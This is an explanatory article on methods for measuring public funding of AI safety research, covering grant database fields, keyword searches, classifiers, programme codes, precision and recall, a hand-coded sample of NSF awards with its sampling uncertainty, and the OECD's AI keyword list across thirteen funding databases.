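# Finding AI safety grants in public funding databases with keywords and machine learning

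## Grant databases, word lists and classifiers

Governments fund much of the artificial intelligence research done at universities, and several publish their grants in searchable databases. Some of these grants go to AI safety, which broadly means work on keeping AI systems from doing harm, whether through malfunction, misuse or the pursuit of unintended goals. Funders publish titles, short descriptions, amounts and programme codes, but the databases have no field for AI safety, so anyone who wants a total has to work out from the other fields which grants to include. Analysts call this tagging, which means assigning a record to a category.

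Researchers and funders have not agreed on a definition of AI safety. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop at the University of Pennsylvania, describes safety as "less well-defined" outside robotics and control. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues*, which sorted a sample of US awards by hand, finds no precise definition of "safe AI" or of "trustworthy AI", the wider policy term for AI that is safe, reliable, explainable, private and fair.

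### What a grant record holds

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) supports about a quarter of federally funded basic research at American universities. NSF's *Award Search Overview* describes a database of awards going back to 1989, which anyone can search by title, abstract, investigator, institution, programme or date, or download one fiscal year at a time. NSF's documentation for programmers lists more than forty fields for each award, but none classifies the research by subject more finely than the name of the programme that funded it.

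The biggest gap is the text of the proposal, which NSF treats as the confidential property of the organisation that submitted it. NSF publishes only the award abstract, a short public description of the project. Besides the title, this is usually the only text about the research that an analyst can search. If applicants explained a safety aim in the proposal but left it out of the abstract, no tagging method will find it. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges this limit for its own sample.

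The record also doesn't break the money down by task. A robotics project might spend a third of its budget on safety, but the database gives one sum for the whole project, so the analyst must count all of it, none of it or a guessed share. *NSF Awards*, AI Analytics' guide to the data, explains that the amount obligated is what NSF has committed so far, which can differ from the total it intends to pay and from what the university has spent. Later amendments can also change the amount. HigherGov, a service that tracks federal contracts and grants, shows that amendments raised an NSF award for science teaching in primary schools from $1,636,068 to $3,564,888, so a copy of the data from the first year would include less than half the money. The database also contains only funded proposals, so a rise in safety awards could mean that NSF favoured the subject more, or just that more people applied.

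CORDIS is the European Union's counterpart, with more than 150,000 projects from 1984 onwards. Its records reproduce the public part of the signed grant agreement: the objectives, dates, programme, call for proposals, funding and participants. It adds summaries of results and links to publications as a project reports back, so older projects have more text to search than new ones. CORDIS's *Frequently Asked Questions* warns that changes to the contract often change the record. Two people who download the same project a year apart may therefore get different figures.

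The funding agency UK Research and Innovation runs Gateway to Research, which records each project's abstract, funder, lead organisation, investigators, dates and value, along with the outcomes that researchers later report. Dimensions, a commercial service from Digital Science, gathers grants from hundreds of funders into one format and adds its own subject categories. This makes it much easier to compare countries, but Dimensions cannot include text that a funder never released. Full proposals and breakdowns of spending by task are missing from these two databases too.

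### One award, field by field

NSF's *RI: Small: Characterizing the Meaning of Human Preferences for AI Alignment* is one of the clearest examples of a safety award in the database. Alignment here means getting an AI system to pursue what its users intend.

| Field | Entry | Use to an analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Award number | 2437426 | Identifies the award across downloads |
| Title | RI: Small: Characterizing the Meaning of Human Preferences for AI Alignment | Names the subject |
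| Abstract | Opens with AI systems that ignore instructions or behave unpredictably, then turns to how they learn from human preferences | The only description of the work |
| Recipient | University of Massachusetts Amherst | None for the subject |
| Principal investigator | Scott D. Niekum | Little, unless one knows the field |
| Primary programme | NSF Research & Related Activities | None: this is a budget account |
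| All programmes | Robust Intelligence; Small Project | Points to AI, not to safety |
| Estimated total | $599,969 | The sum expected over the whole award |
| Funds obligated | $599,969 | The sum committed so far |
| Type | Standard Grant | None for the subject |
| Period | 1 September 2025 to 31 August 2028 | Places the award in a year |

A person who knows the field can recognise the grant as AI safety work from the title alone. A computer has to reach the same conclusion from the same few words. The programme fields don't help, because Robust Intelligence, abbreviated "RI" in the title, is a general NSF programme for AI research. The opening sentences of the abstract discuss unreliable systems but do not contain the word "safety".

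Other records have missing or inconsistent fields. NSF's *POSE: Phase I: OpenTrustLLM* is an award for open-source tools to test how trustworthy language models are. The copy of its record at AI Analytics has an empty programme field and lists $320,000 obligated against an estimated total of $300,000. An analyst adding up funding has to choose one of these two columns and use it for every grant.

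### Four ways of tagging

The oldest method is to search for records that contain words or phrases from a keyword list. NSF's own search page works this way. It ignores capitalization, treats words in quotation marks as a phrase, and lets users combine terms with AND, OR and NOT. In the keyword field, an asterisk stands for any ending, so "align\*" finds both "aligned" and "alignment". A sensible list for safety grants would require both an AI term and a safety term in the same record. Anyone can rerun such a search and see which words matched each award, but the search treats a word the same way whatever it means in its sentence.

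Some databases come with subject labels. CORDIS labels its projects using EuroSciVoc, a taxonomy of scientific fields. Software matches the text of each project to fields, and people check and correct the matches. The labels save the analyst work, but someone else chose the categories, and if the taxonomy has nothing narrower than "artificial intelligence", the labels can't separate safety projects from other AI projects. The checks also miss some odd labels. CORDIS puts a data service for the social sciences and humanities under ecology, among other headings, presumably because the project description mentions a "cloud ecosystem".

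A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to decide whether a text belongs to a category. People first read a few hundred or a few thousand records and label each by hand under written rules. The program then learns which words and combinations of words distinguish the safety records from the rest, and uses them to score new records. The analyst chooses the score above which a record is tagged. Raising this cut-off excludes more doubtful awards but also more genuine ones. Because the score depends on all the words in an abstract, a classifier can tag an award that uses none of the obvious ones. It also reproduces the labellers' mistakes and their idea of the subject, so the written definition of AI safety research they work from matters at least as much as the software.

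A large language model can identify AI safety grants without labelled examples. The analyst writes the definition into a prompt, adds the title and abstract, and asks whether the award fits. *NSF-Scify* (Rao, You and colleagues, 2025) used a 2024 model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a similar way on NSF abstracts, but to extract each abstract's scientific claims and proposed research. A check of 120 awards found that most of the extracted claims were right, but that the model had missed many others. Records can also be lost before any tagging begins. Of the more than half a million awards downloaded for the study, only 412,155 were in usable form. It is still unclear how much a language model's answers change with the wording of the prompt or a new version of the model, and it is harder than with a keyword list to explain why a given award was included.

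### Selecting by programme code

An analyst can also ignore the text and take every award from a programme dedicated to safety, since the funder has in effect already tagged those awards. NSF gives each award codes for the programmes that funded it, and its search guide recommends an exact programme name or code as the most accurate way to search. The obvious one to search for is Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, from which NSF announced eleven projects worth $10.9 million. The European equivalent of a programme is the topic, a subject within a call for proposals. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *How to use CORDIS* explains how to filter projects by topic, and Ideal-ist, a network that advises applicants for EU funds, lists a 2024 topic on robust and explainable AI. The UK AI Security Institute has funded 60 projects through a round devoted to alignment.

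Searching by the code for NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme misses many relevant grants. Niekum's award came through Robust Intelligence, as did one to Sharon Li for what the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *CS Professor Sharon Li wins NSF CAREER award* (2023) describes as "safe, adaptive, and long-term beneficial learning algorithms". The search misses Li's award, even though it finds another at her university on a closely related subject, one of the programme's eleven. NSF's *CAREER: Responsiveness to Heterogeneous Preferences in AI Alignment and Deployment*, at Cornell University, carries only a general code for artificial intelligence and the one for early-career awards. According to the Federation of American Scientists, NSF's dedicated programmes in trustworthy AI received around $20 million a year, or 2.5 per cent of the nearly $800 million for AI research, but trustworthy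 AI made up a share several times higher in a sample the federation sorted by hand.

Codes are also unreliable for tracking funding over time. NSF's call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), had deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024, and NSF has since archived the programme. A chart based on its code would show safety funding starting in 2023 and stopping soon afterwards, regardless of what the rest of the agency funded. The Data Rescue Project's *NSF Awards Search* (2025) notes that NSF lengthened its codes from four digits to six in April 2024, so 4634 became 463400. An analyst who matches old codes against new files can miss awards without noticing. The awards also include private money, because Open Philanthropy, a private grantmaker, recommended $5 million to NSF for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which NSF passed on to researchers through the programme.

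### Precision, recall and prevalence

Three measures describe how well these methods work. Suppose a collection holds 100 awards. Careful readers would judge 10 of them to be about AI safety, and a keyword list tags 12.

| | Truly AI safety | Not AI safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Not tagged | 4 | 84 | 88 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Precision is the share of tagged records that truly belong to the category, here 6 out of 12, or 50 per cent. Recall is the share of records in the category that the method tagged, here 6 out of 10, or 60 per cent. Prevalence is the share of all records that belong to the category, here 10 out of 100, or 10 per cent.

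The total of 12 is close to the true 10, but six of the awards on the list are wrong and four genuine ones are missing. The false hits more than offset the misses, so a plausible total is no evidence that the tagging was good. A list of the "top recipients of safety funding" drawn from those 12 awards could be badly wrong. Overall accuracy is also misleading, because the list classified 90 of the 100 awards correctly, and a list that tagged nothing would have done equally well.

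An analyst who has just run a search sees only the right-hand column, 12 tagged records and 88 untagged. To fill in the rest, people have to read records, including some that the search left out. Reading the 12 tagged records gives precision. Measuring recall takes more work because the four missed awards are somewhere among the 88, and in a real database they would be among tens or hundreds of thousands of records.

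### Why safety words are hard to search

Most AI safety terms are ordinary words that other sciences were already using. "Safety" appears in research on food, roads, medicines and chemical plants. "Robust" describes statistical estimates that survive a few bad data points, and crops that survive drought. Biologists align DNA sequences and astronomers align mirrors. "Bias" can be a prejudice in a hiring program, a systematic error in a survey or a voltage across a transistor. NSF's simple search also covers programme names as well as abstracts, so searching for "robust" should return every award from the Robust Intelligence programme, whatever the project is about.

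Adding a term for computing removes many false hits but not all. NSF's *CAREER: Safety by Design: Protecting Adolescents from Online Risks* is a $550,000 award about technology with "safety" in its title, but it concerns the risks teenagers face online. NSF's *CAREER: Safety, Human-(mis)alignment, and Interaction-awareness in Control* is harder to classify. Its title contains two common safety terms, and the project deals with autonomous systems that operate around people in transport, health care and manufacturing. It comes from control engineering, the study of how to keep machines within set limits. Someone who takes AI safety to include self-driving cars would keep it, while someone concerned with the goals of advanced general-purpose AI might not, and a better word list can't resolve that difference.

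Keyword searches also miss relevant grants, and these errors are harder to see than false matches. All eleven titles that NSF announced under Safe Learning-Enabled Systems contain "safe" or "safety", as the programme's name would suggest, but applicants to general programmes have less reason to use either word. NSF gave Northeastern University $9 million for a platform on which researchers can examine the internal computations of large language models. Many people in the field would count that as safety research, because understanding how a model reaches its output is one way to catch it going wrong, but the announcement presents the project as a study of how the models work and how they will affect society. NSF describes an award in Providence, Rhode Island, as work to learn several models of what people want from an AI system, but the award's title has no safety word. An EU project listed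 in CORDIS is also meant to make AI systems open to scrutiny, and there is no safety word in its title, *An agentic, multi-layer, GenAI-powered backbone to make an AI system explainable*. Adding "explainable", "human preferences" and "internal computations" to the word list would catch all three, but it would also return marketing studies of human preferences and projects building explainable models to predict crop yields.

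## A hand-coded sample of US National Science Foundation awards, 2018 to 2022

*Trust Issues*, from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group in Washington, is the most direct published attempt to measure US funding for this kind of research. The group searched for AI awards of every kind rather than for safety words, drew a random sample and sorted it by reading the abstracts. The study is by Alexander and Kaushik and dates from September 2023, according to the bibliography of *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024). It covers NSF's fiscal years 2018 to 2022 (October 2017 to September 2022).

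NSF and the White House had been giving trustworthy AI more and more prominence in their strategy documents, and the study examined whether NSF's grants had followed. It estimated a share of AI funding, not a total in dollars, because a share shows how NSF ranks the subject against other AI research. It covered only the computing directorate, which is NSF's main funder of AI but leaves out much of the agency's AI spending. In NSF's plan for fiscal year 2024, the computing directorate had $342.18 million of the agency's $635.65 million for AI, or 54 per cent. The engineering directorate had another $77.80 million, and it could easily be funding research on the safe control of robots and vehicles.

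### A deliberately wide search

The searches used nine terms in the keyword field of NSF's award search: "AI", "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "ML", "computer vision", "natural language processing", "NLP", "reinforcement learning" and "RL". There was one search for each fiscal year, covering both active and expired awards, and each returned about 1,000 awards. *FY 2021 Merit Review Digest* (Rissi, 2023), which reports NSF's yearly statistics on proposals, lists 2,098 competitive awards by the computing directorate in 2018 and 1,739 in 2021. The searches therefore kept roughly half of what the directorate funded.

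Many of those awards had little to do with AI, as one would expect from the abbreviations. NSF's search ignores capitalization, so it treats "ML" and "ml" as the same term, and ML is also a family of programming languages. An abstract about network hardware might also mention machine learning once, as a possible use. The authors favoured recall over precision at this step because they planned to read the abstracts anyway and could discard irrelevant awards then, but they couldn't recover awards that the search had missed.

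A further advantage, and a more important one for AI safety, is that none of the nine search terms is a safety term. A project on explaining a model's outputs enters the pool if its abstract contains "machine learning", even if it never uses "safe", "robust" or "trustworthy". A person who has read the whole abstract then decides whether the project counts as safety. The drawback is that much of the reading goes on irrelevant awards. If half the pool is not about AI, 100 abstracts yield only 50 that count towards the estimate.

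The authors believed that the search had caught nearly all the directorate's AI awards, but they report no check of the awards it left out. The list of search terms omits "deep learning", "neural network", "robotics" and "language model", so the search would miss an abstract that used only those terms. If the missing awards resembled the ones found, the share would hardly change. But the abstract of a fairness project may well use "algorithms" or "automated decisions" instead of "AI", and if the search missed such projects more often than others, the study's estimate is too low. Reading a random hundred of the rejected awards would have given some idea of the size of the problem.

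The search is also hard to repeat exactly, because the study separates its search terms with commas, whereas NSF's guide combines terms with a capitalized OR and doesn't explain what a comma does. The pool of about 1,000 suggests that the search returned awards that matched any one of the terms.

### Reading 500 abstracts

For each year, the authors gave every award a random number and took the 100 awards with the lowest numbers. They read the titles and abstracts of these 500 awards and assigned each award to one of seven categories based on its main research direction. Four of the categories make up trustworthy AI, and the other three are for comparison or for removing awards that don't belong.

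| Category | What the authors put in it | Their example or note |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability/explainability | Work on understanding how a model reaches its decisions, or on models that are easier to understand | Finding which features of a résumé affect its score from a ranking algorithm |
| Robustness/safety | Work on reliability in unfamiliar conditions and against inputs designed to cause errors | Training an image model on data that teaches it real patterns, not accidental ones |
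| Fairness/non-discrimination | Work on making models less biased | Training racial or gender bias out of a model |
| Privacy preservation | Work on making AI less intrusive | An algorithm that learns without private data |
| Capabilities | Work on making AI more competent, and general resources for AI research | A model with record results on an image benchmark; university computing clusters |
| Application of AI | Use of existing methods in another field | Testing a hypothesis about climate with machine learning |
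| Other | Awards that are not about AI | Removed before calculating shares |

The four directions come mainly from the definition of trustworthy AI used by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency. The authors concede that none of them has clear boundaries. Robustness/safety is the closest to AI safety, though its definition is mostly about systems that face conditions unlike those they were trained on. It also includes projects that identify risks and ways of failing. Alignment has no category of its own, so if Niekum's project on human preferences had fallen in the period, a coder could reasonably have put it under either robustness/safety or capabilities.

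Many NSF abstracts promise to recruit researchers from underrepresented groups, so a keyword search for terms related to discrimination or inclusion would return a large number of them, whatever the research was about. The authors counted an award under fairness only if it aimed to make the models themselves less biased, which is easy to judge by reading but very hard to detect with keywords.

Other decisions were less clear. Some projects had several aims, so the authors could add a second and a third direction. They classed a new method that performs better and is also easier to interpret as capabilities first and interpretability second. Someone else might reverse the order, and the award would then count as trustworthy AI in the main estimate. The authors call many of these decisions "judgment calls". They hoped that specific directions would produce more agreement than a plain choice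 between "trustworthy" and "not trustworthy". That seems sensible, but they report no test of it and no figure for inter-coder agreement, which is how often two people working separately would choose the same category.

The border between "application of AI" and "other" also affects the share of funding for trustworthy AI, although neither is a safety category, because it determines which awards count as AI. Suppose a year's sample has 50 AI awards of equal size, of which 6 are mainly about trustworthy AI. The share is 12 per cent. If a stricter coder decides that 15 of the applications only mention machine learning in passing and moves them to "other", the share becomes 6 out of 35, or 17 per cent. The study links to a spreadsheet of its decisions, so a second coder could go through the same awards.

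### The shares

The authors estimate that awards mainly about one of the four directions received roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the directorate's AI money in most years. Including awards only partly about one of them raises the share to about 18 per cent over the five years. This higher figure is generous because it includes the full value of projects for which trustworthiness was a second or third aim.

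Robustness and safety received about 6 per cent, usually the largest share of the four. Interpretability and fairness received about 2 per cent each. The authors saw no clear trend in any of these or in the total.

Privacy is the exception. Its share rose, but the study gives inconsistent figures for the increase. The opening summary gives a rise from 0.1 per cent to about 5 per cent, while the body gives one from under 1 per cent in 2018 to over 6 per cent in 2022. The starting figures are compatible, but the final ones are not. The authors place the increase around fiscal year 2020 and don't know its cause.

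The rise in privacy and the flat total are also somewhat in tension. If robustness, interpretability and fairness had stayed at about 6, 2 and 2 per cent, the total should have climbed from about 10 per cent to 15 or 16. For the total to stay level, those three would have had to fall by about five points combined. Both descriptions can still be fair, because figures from samples of this size would vary a good deal from year to year.

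The National Science Foundation's *Directorate for Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE)*, the directorate's chapter in the agency's budget request for 2023, records $344.00 million of spending on AI in fiscal year 2021. Of that, 10 to 15 per cent would be between $34 million and $52 million a year, and the 6 per cent for robustness and safety would be about $21 million. These estimates assume that NSF's budget office and the authors meant the same thing by AI, which nobody has checked.

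### What 100 awards a year can support

The authors ask readers to treat their figures cautiously and call them "neither exact nor conclusive", mostly because awards are difficult to categorize. They worried less about the size of the sample, and did not expect "massive shifts" from reading 20 or 30 per cent of the pool instead of 10. They are right that a larger random sample would give the same answer on average, but any single sample can differ noticeably from that average, and a small one often does.

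The number that matters is how many of the 100 awards were about AI, because the authors removed the rest before calculating shares. The text of the study does not give it. Suppose that it was 50 in a given year and that 3 of those were about robustness. The share is then 6 per cent. A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 out of 100 samples. The simplest textbook formula gives 6 per cent plus or minus 6.6, which runs below zero and so is clearly unsuitable for such small counts. The Wilson interval copes better. With *p* for the share in the sample, *n* for the number of awards and *z* equal to 1.96, its two ends are:

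(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 3 awards out of 50, the interval is centred on 9.1 per cent and extends 7.1 points either way, so it runs from about 2 to 16 per cent. The same formula gives the other ranges below. The counts are illustrative, chosen to match the published shares, with every award counted as the same size.

| Illustrative count | Share | 95 per cent interval |
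|---|---|---|
| Interpretability or fairness, one year: 1 of 50 | 2% | 0.4 to 10% |
| Robustness, one year: 3 of 50 | 6% | 2 to 16% |
| All four directions, one year: 6 of 50 | 12% | 6 to 24% |
| Robustness, five years: 15 of 250 | 6% | 4 to 10% |
| All four directions, five years: 30 of 250 | 12% | 9 to 17% |

The five-year averages are much more useful than the yearly figures, any one of which could be half or double the true share. The averages support a statement such as "somewhere around a tenth or a seventh of AI awards", and they make it fairly safe to say that trustworthy AI was a small part of the whole. Drawing a tenth of the pool, instead of a tiny fraction, narrows the uncertainty ranges by only about 5 per cent.

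Two rough calculations suggest that 50 AI awards in a year's sample is possible but may be high. The computing directorate's average research grant in 2021 was $224,030 a year for 3.1 years, or about $694,000. If the directorate had spent all of its $344.00 million for AI on grants of that size, it would have funded about 500, half of the 1,000 awards returned by a search. GovCIO Media's *NSF Funded 500 New AI Programs in 2023 With More to Come* reports about 500 new AI projects across the whole of NSF in fiscal year 2023. If the directorate made 54 per cent of these, in line with its share of the money, it had about 270, or 27 in every 100 awards in the pool. With 30 AI awards in a year's sample and 2 of them about robustness, the interval would widen to between 2 and 21 per cent.

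### Large awards and yearly trends

The study reports shares of money, which makes the uncertainty greater still because awards differ so much in size. If there were 50 AI awards of $500,000 each and 3 were about robustness, robustness would have 6 per cent of both the awards and the money. If one of those three were instead worth $5 million, robustness would still have 6 per cent of the awards but 20 per cent of the money. The result for the year would then depend on whether the random sample included that one award.

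NSF awards are uneven in this way. The directorate's median research grant in 2021 was $166,549 a year, but a minority of large grants raised the average to $224,030. Statisticians often measure the effect of this unevenness with an effective sample size, which is the square of the total award money divided by the sum of the squared awards. If award sizes follow a lognormal distribution, a common model for amounts with a few very large values, the effective size is the number of awards divided by the square of the ratio of average to median. Here that ratio is 1.345 and its square is 1.81, so 50 awards provide about as much information as 28 equal ones. The interval around 6 per cent then runs from about 1.5 to 21 per cent.

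Even this leaves out the very largest awards. In 2021 the directorate spent $40.55 million, or 12 per cent of its AI money, on the National AI Research Institutes, which are large centres spread over several universities. A sample of one award in ten might include several of them or none. George Washington University's *GW to Co-Lead New $20 million NSF Artificial Intelligence Institute* (2023) announced a further institute, devoted entirely to trustworthy AI, in May of that year, just after the study's period. A single award of $20 million among 50 AI awards that otherwise averaged $694,000 would account for more than a third of the year's money. It would be better to read all the largest awards and sample only the rest.

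The yearly trends are therefore weak evidence. If the true share had been 12 per cent in all five years, samples of 50 equal-sized awards would typically have produced estimates spread over about ten percentage points. The published totals mostly stayed within a five-point range, which is steadier than expected, but they could still hide a real rise or fall of several points. The conclusion that NSF's spending did not follow its rhetoric may be right, but the sample is too small to establish it.

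The rise in privacy research is the most striking result, but it could rest on very few awards. Fifty AI awards of average size total about $35 million. A share of 0.1 per cent is about $35,000, which is less than a typical research grant and closer to the cost of a workshop. A share of 5 per cent is about $1.7 million, or two to three average grants. The difference between 2018 and 2022 might therefore be due to only three awards. If two years' samples of 50 contain three privacy awards between them, all three will fall in the same year about 24 per cent of the time by chance. The authors saw the increase begin around 2020, and if it also appears in the years in between, chance is a less likely explanation. Still, it would be unwise to base a policy argument on the increase without reading more of the awards.

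The number of extra abstracts needed depends on the size of the change an analyst wants to detect. By the standard formula for comparing two shares, an analyst would need about 350 AI awards from each of two years to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in robustness's share of AI awards from 6 to 12 per cent. If half the pool is about AI, that means reading about 700 abstracts for each year, seven times as many as the authors read. Detecting the same change in robustness's share of funding would require reading more abstracts.

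### Awards after 2022

No repeat of the study for later years seems to have been published. This is a serious gap, because the study's last awards date from September 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT, and its recommendations to NSF include paying particular attention to large models such as GPT-4. NSF has published some figures for the years since, but they measure other things. The $10.9 million for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems is the total for one programme, and the agency's table of AI funding for 2024 divides the money by directorate, with no line for trustworthy AI.

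NSF may be able to produce such a figure internally. Its *Artificial Intelligence Policy and Strategy* includes a list, updated in December 2025, of the agency's own uses of AI. One entry is a tool that sorts the computing directorate's proposals into budget areas, with separate categories for "AI" and "Trustworthy AI". The tool uses BERT, Google's 2018 language model, to give each proposal a probability for every category, and staff can set a cut-off. The developers trained it on 80 per cent of the proposals that already had category tags and tested it on the rest, but the entry gives no accuracy figures and lists the tool as not yet deployed. Outside analysts can't reproduce the results because NSF keeps the proposals confidential. But NSF could run the tool on the proposals behind the federation's 500 awards and publish how often the tool and the federation agreed.

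## The OECD's AI word list applied to thirteen funding databases

The federation's nine search terms let in many awards that had little to do with AI. This did no harm because people then read the abstracts. An analyst who wants totals from a dozen funders over two decades can't read everything, so the word list has to be accurate enough to use on its own. Yamashita, Murakami and colleagues (2021) built such a list at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, and described it in *Measuring the AI content of government-funded R&D projects*. The study covers AI projects in general and does not single out AI safety. It was the trial run for Fundstat, an OECD initiative that analyses government funding of research and development (R&D) using descriptions of individual projects.

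The definition of an AI project covers both projects that help create AI tools and projects that use existing tools to make a new contribution to another field, such as medicine. The Federation of American Scientists put the second kind in a separate category, but Fundstat includes both kinds in one total.

### Building the list

The team's summary, *A new approach to measuring government investment in AI-related R&D*, describes the procedure. The team began with a base list that combined AI terms from the Medical Subject Headings, a hierarchy of keywords from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), with the list from an influential earlier paper on AI research.

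People who write such lists by hand forget terms, and they don't know which ones they have forgotten. The team therefore looked for more with word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers called a vector. The team's program, word2vec, learns these numbers from a large body of text by predicting which words occur near one another. Words that occur in similar surroundings end up with similar vectors. Analysts usually measure the similarity of two vectors *u* and *v* by the cosine of the angle between them:

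cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) ÷ (|*u*| × |*v*|)

Here *u* · *v* is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |*u*| is the length of the vector, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Real vectors usually have a few hundred numbers, but this example uses two. If "machine learning" is (4, 1), "deep learning" is (3, 1) and "rainfall" is (1, 4), the cosine is 0.997 for "machine learning" and "deep learning" and 0.47 for "machine learning" and "rainfall", so only "deep learning" would become a candidate for the list.

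The team compared the words in a collection of AI journals with the base list, kept the most similar ones as candidates, and removed those that were too ambiguous. It then repeated both steps on the texts in the grant databases. Applicants describe their work differently to a funder than to the readers of a specialist journal, so a list drawn only from journals could miss terms that appear in grant applications.

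The pruning needs human judgement, because terms used in similar contexts aren't always related in meaning. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, has published a list of terms that word2vec found similar to AI. The first two are "optimization_algorithm" and "convolutional_neural". Engineers also use optimization algorithms to schedule trains and shape aircraft wings. "Convolutional neural" is a fragment of "convolutional neural network". Word2vec also gives each term a single vector that mixes all its senses, so it can't separate a network of brain cells from a network in a computer.

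### One core term or two others

In the last step, the team dealt with that ambiguity by dividing its list into core terms, which clearly refer to AI, and non-core terms, which can also mean something else. "Machine learning" and "computer vision" are core terms, while "neural network" is non-core. A project counts as AI-related if its abstract contains at least one core term or at least two non-core terms.

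An invented biology abstract reads: "We will study how a neural network in the zebrafish spinal cord controls swimming. We will record the activity of its cells before and after injury." It has no core term and only one non-core term, "neural network", so the rule correctly leaves it out. An invented engineering abstract reads: "We will train a neural network to find cracks in railway bridges. We will compare its pattern recognition with that of experienced inspectors." If "pattern recognition" is also on the non-core list, this abstract has two non-core terms and the rule correctly tags it.

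Small changes to the wording would reverse both results. Without its second sentence, the bridge project's description would still be about AI but would have only one non-core term, so the rule would miss it. If the biologists also planned to study the fish's "pattern recognition" of predators, the rule would tag a project with no AI in it. If they mentioned using machine learning to count cells, that one core term would be enough to tag the project. The tag might be correct under the OECD's definition, but the whole grant would count as AI funding, not just the money for counting cells.

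The benefit of requiring two terms depends on how often they occur together in abstracts unrelated to AI. Suppose there are 100,000 such abstracts, of which 1,000 contain "neural network" and 1,000 contain "pattern recognition". If the terms occurred independently, 10 abstracts would contain both and be wrongly counted as AI. A rule that accepted either term alone would make 1,990 errors. In practice the same neuroscientists use both terms, so the number of errors would be between 10 and 1,990. The rule works best when the non-AI meanings of the non-core terms belong to different fields.

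### How well the terms were checked

*A new approach to measuring government investment in AI-related R&D* explains how the team chose its terms but gives no figures for precision or recall. Pruning terms that look wrong to an expert does not measure either one.

Liu, Shapira and Yue (2021), in *Tracking developments in artificial intelligence research*, used a more formal check on a list they made for scientific papers rather than grants. They started with a core search of ten terms and had 204 more candidate terms. For each candidate, they calculated a "hit ratio", the share of the papers containing it that the core search also found. They accepted candidates with a ratio of at least 70 per cent and rejected those at 30 per cent or below. For each one in between, they read 25 randomly chosen abstracts that contained it but no core term, and kept it if more than half of the abstracts were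 about AI.

This check takes little work and anyone can repeat it, but 25 abstracts are too few to decide a close case. If 13 of them are about AI, the candidate passes with 52 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 34 to 70 per cent. The hit ratio also favours terms that usually appear with words already in the search. A candidate with a ratio of 95 per cent is therefore safe to add but brings in few new papers. A term from a new branch of research with its own vocabulary will tend to score low and be excluded, which would be a serious weakness in a search for AI safety because much of the work is recent.

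The two teams also disagree about "neural net", the standard example of an ambiguous term. Liu and colleagues made it, with any ending, one of their ten core terms, so their search would accept a paper on neural networks in zebrafish. Both lists came out in 2021. Neither choice is obviously wrong, since treating the term as core finds more AI research but also lets in more biology.

### Thirteen databases in several languages

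Fundstat's first study covered databases from eight countries and the European Union. Four of them lacked data for a long enough common period, so the team left them out when it compared 2008 with 2018.

| Country or body | Database or funder | In the 2008–2018 comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Australian Research Council | Yes |
| Canada | Canadian Institutes of Health Research | Yes |
| Canada | Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council | No |
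| France | National Research Agency | Yes |
| Japan | KAKEN, grants-in-aid for scientific research | Yes |
| Japan | Agency for Medical Research and Development | No |
| Netherlands | Dutch Research Council | No |
| Spain | National research plan | No |
| United Kingdom | Gateway to Research, research councils | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Gateway to Research, Innovate UK | Yes |
| United States | National Institutes of Health | Yes |
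| United States | National Science Foundation | Yes |
| European Union | CORDIS | Yes |

The thirteen databases don't cover Germany, China or the US defence research agency DARPA, which has funded a good deal of AI research. The totals below therefore don't measure all public spending on AI.

Some funders don't publish their project descriptions. The OECD can send these agencies a program to run on their own records, and the agencies return only the results, such as the number of projects that contain a term. NSF could run a list of AI safety terms on its confidential proposals in the same way and publish the counts. Outsiders couldn't read the tagged proposals to find false hits, so NSF staff would have to check for them.

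Most KAKEN descriptions are in Japanese, so an English word list can't match them until someone translates either the list or the descriptions. Kimura-Ida (2026), in *Cross-lingual Comparison of Research Funding Projects with Multilingual Sentence-BERT*, measured how much translation alters such texts. She translated 1,000 Japanese projects with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 language model, and turned both versions into vectors with a multilingual program. For each version, she then found the ten most similar projects from NIH, NSF and UK Research and Innovation. On average, the two sets of ten had only 2.9 projects in common. The study didn't measure how translation affects the OECD's list or the tagging of AI projects.

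Machine translation was probably not the main cause of the low overlap. For another 1,000 projects, the researchers had written their own English descriptions, and the overlap was even lower, at 2.2. Part of the difference must come from the program that makes the vectors, or from researchers who say slightly different things in each language. The two versions of a project were closer to each other than to their English neighbours, with an average distance of 0.62 against about 0.75. A translated text therefore usually stays in the right general area, but its exact position shifts.

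A keyword rule depends on individual words, so these averages are only a rough guide to its errors. "Machine learning" has a standard equivalent in Japanese and should be translated correctly, but safety terms are more error-prone. For example, the Spanish word "seguridad" means both safety and security, and translating it as "safety" could add a project on protecting AI systems from hackers to the safety total.

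### Growth from 2001 to 2019

The tagged projects received $207 million in 2001 and almost $3.6 billion in 2019, about seventeen times as much. This overstates the growth because some funders have no data for the early years. For example, if two agencies each spent $100 million on AI in 2001 and $500 million in 2019, but the records of one start in 2010, the recorded total rises tenfold, from $100 million to $1 billion, although each agency's spending rose fivefold.

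For the nine sources with comparable data, funding rose about fourfold, from $525 million in 2008 to $2.2 billion in 2018. Most of the difference between this and the seventeenfold increase comes from the length of the periods. Seventeenfold growth over eighteen years is about 17 per cent a year, and the comparable sources grew by about 15 per cent a year over ten. The team's description of the overstatement as slight therefore seems fair.

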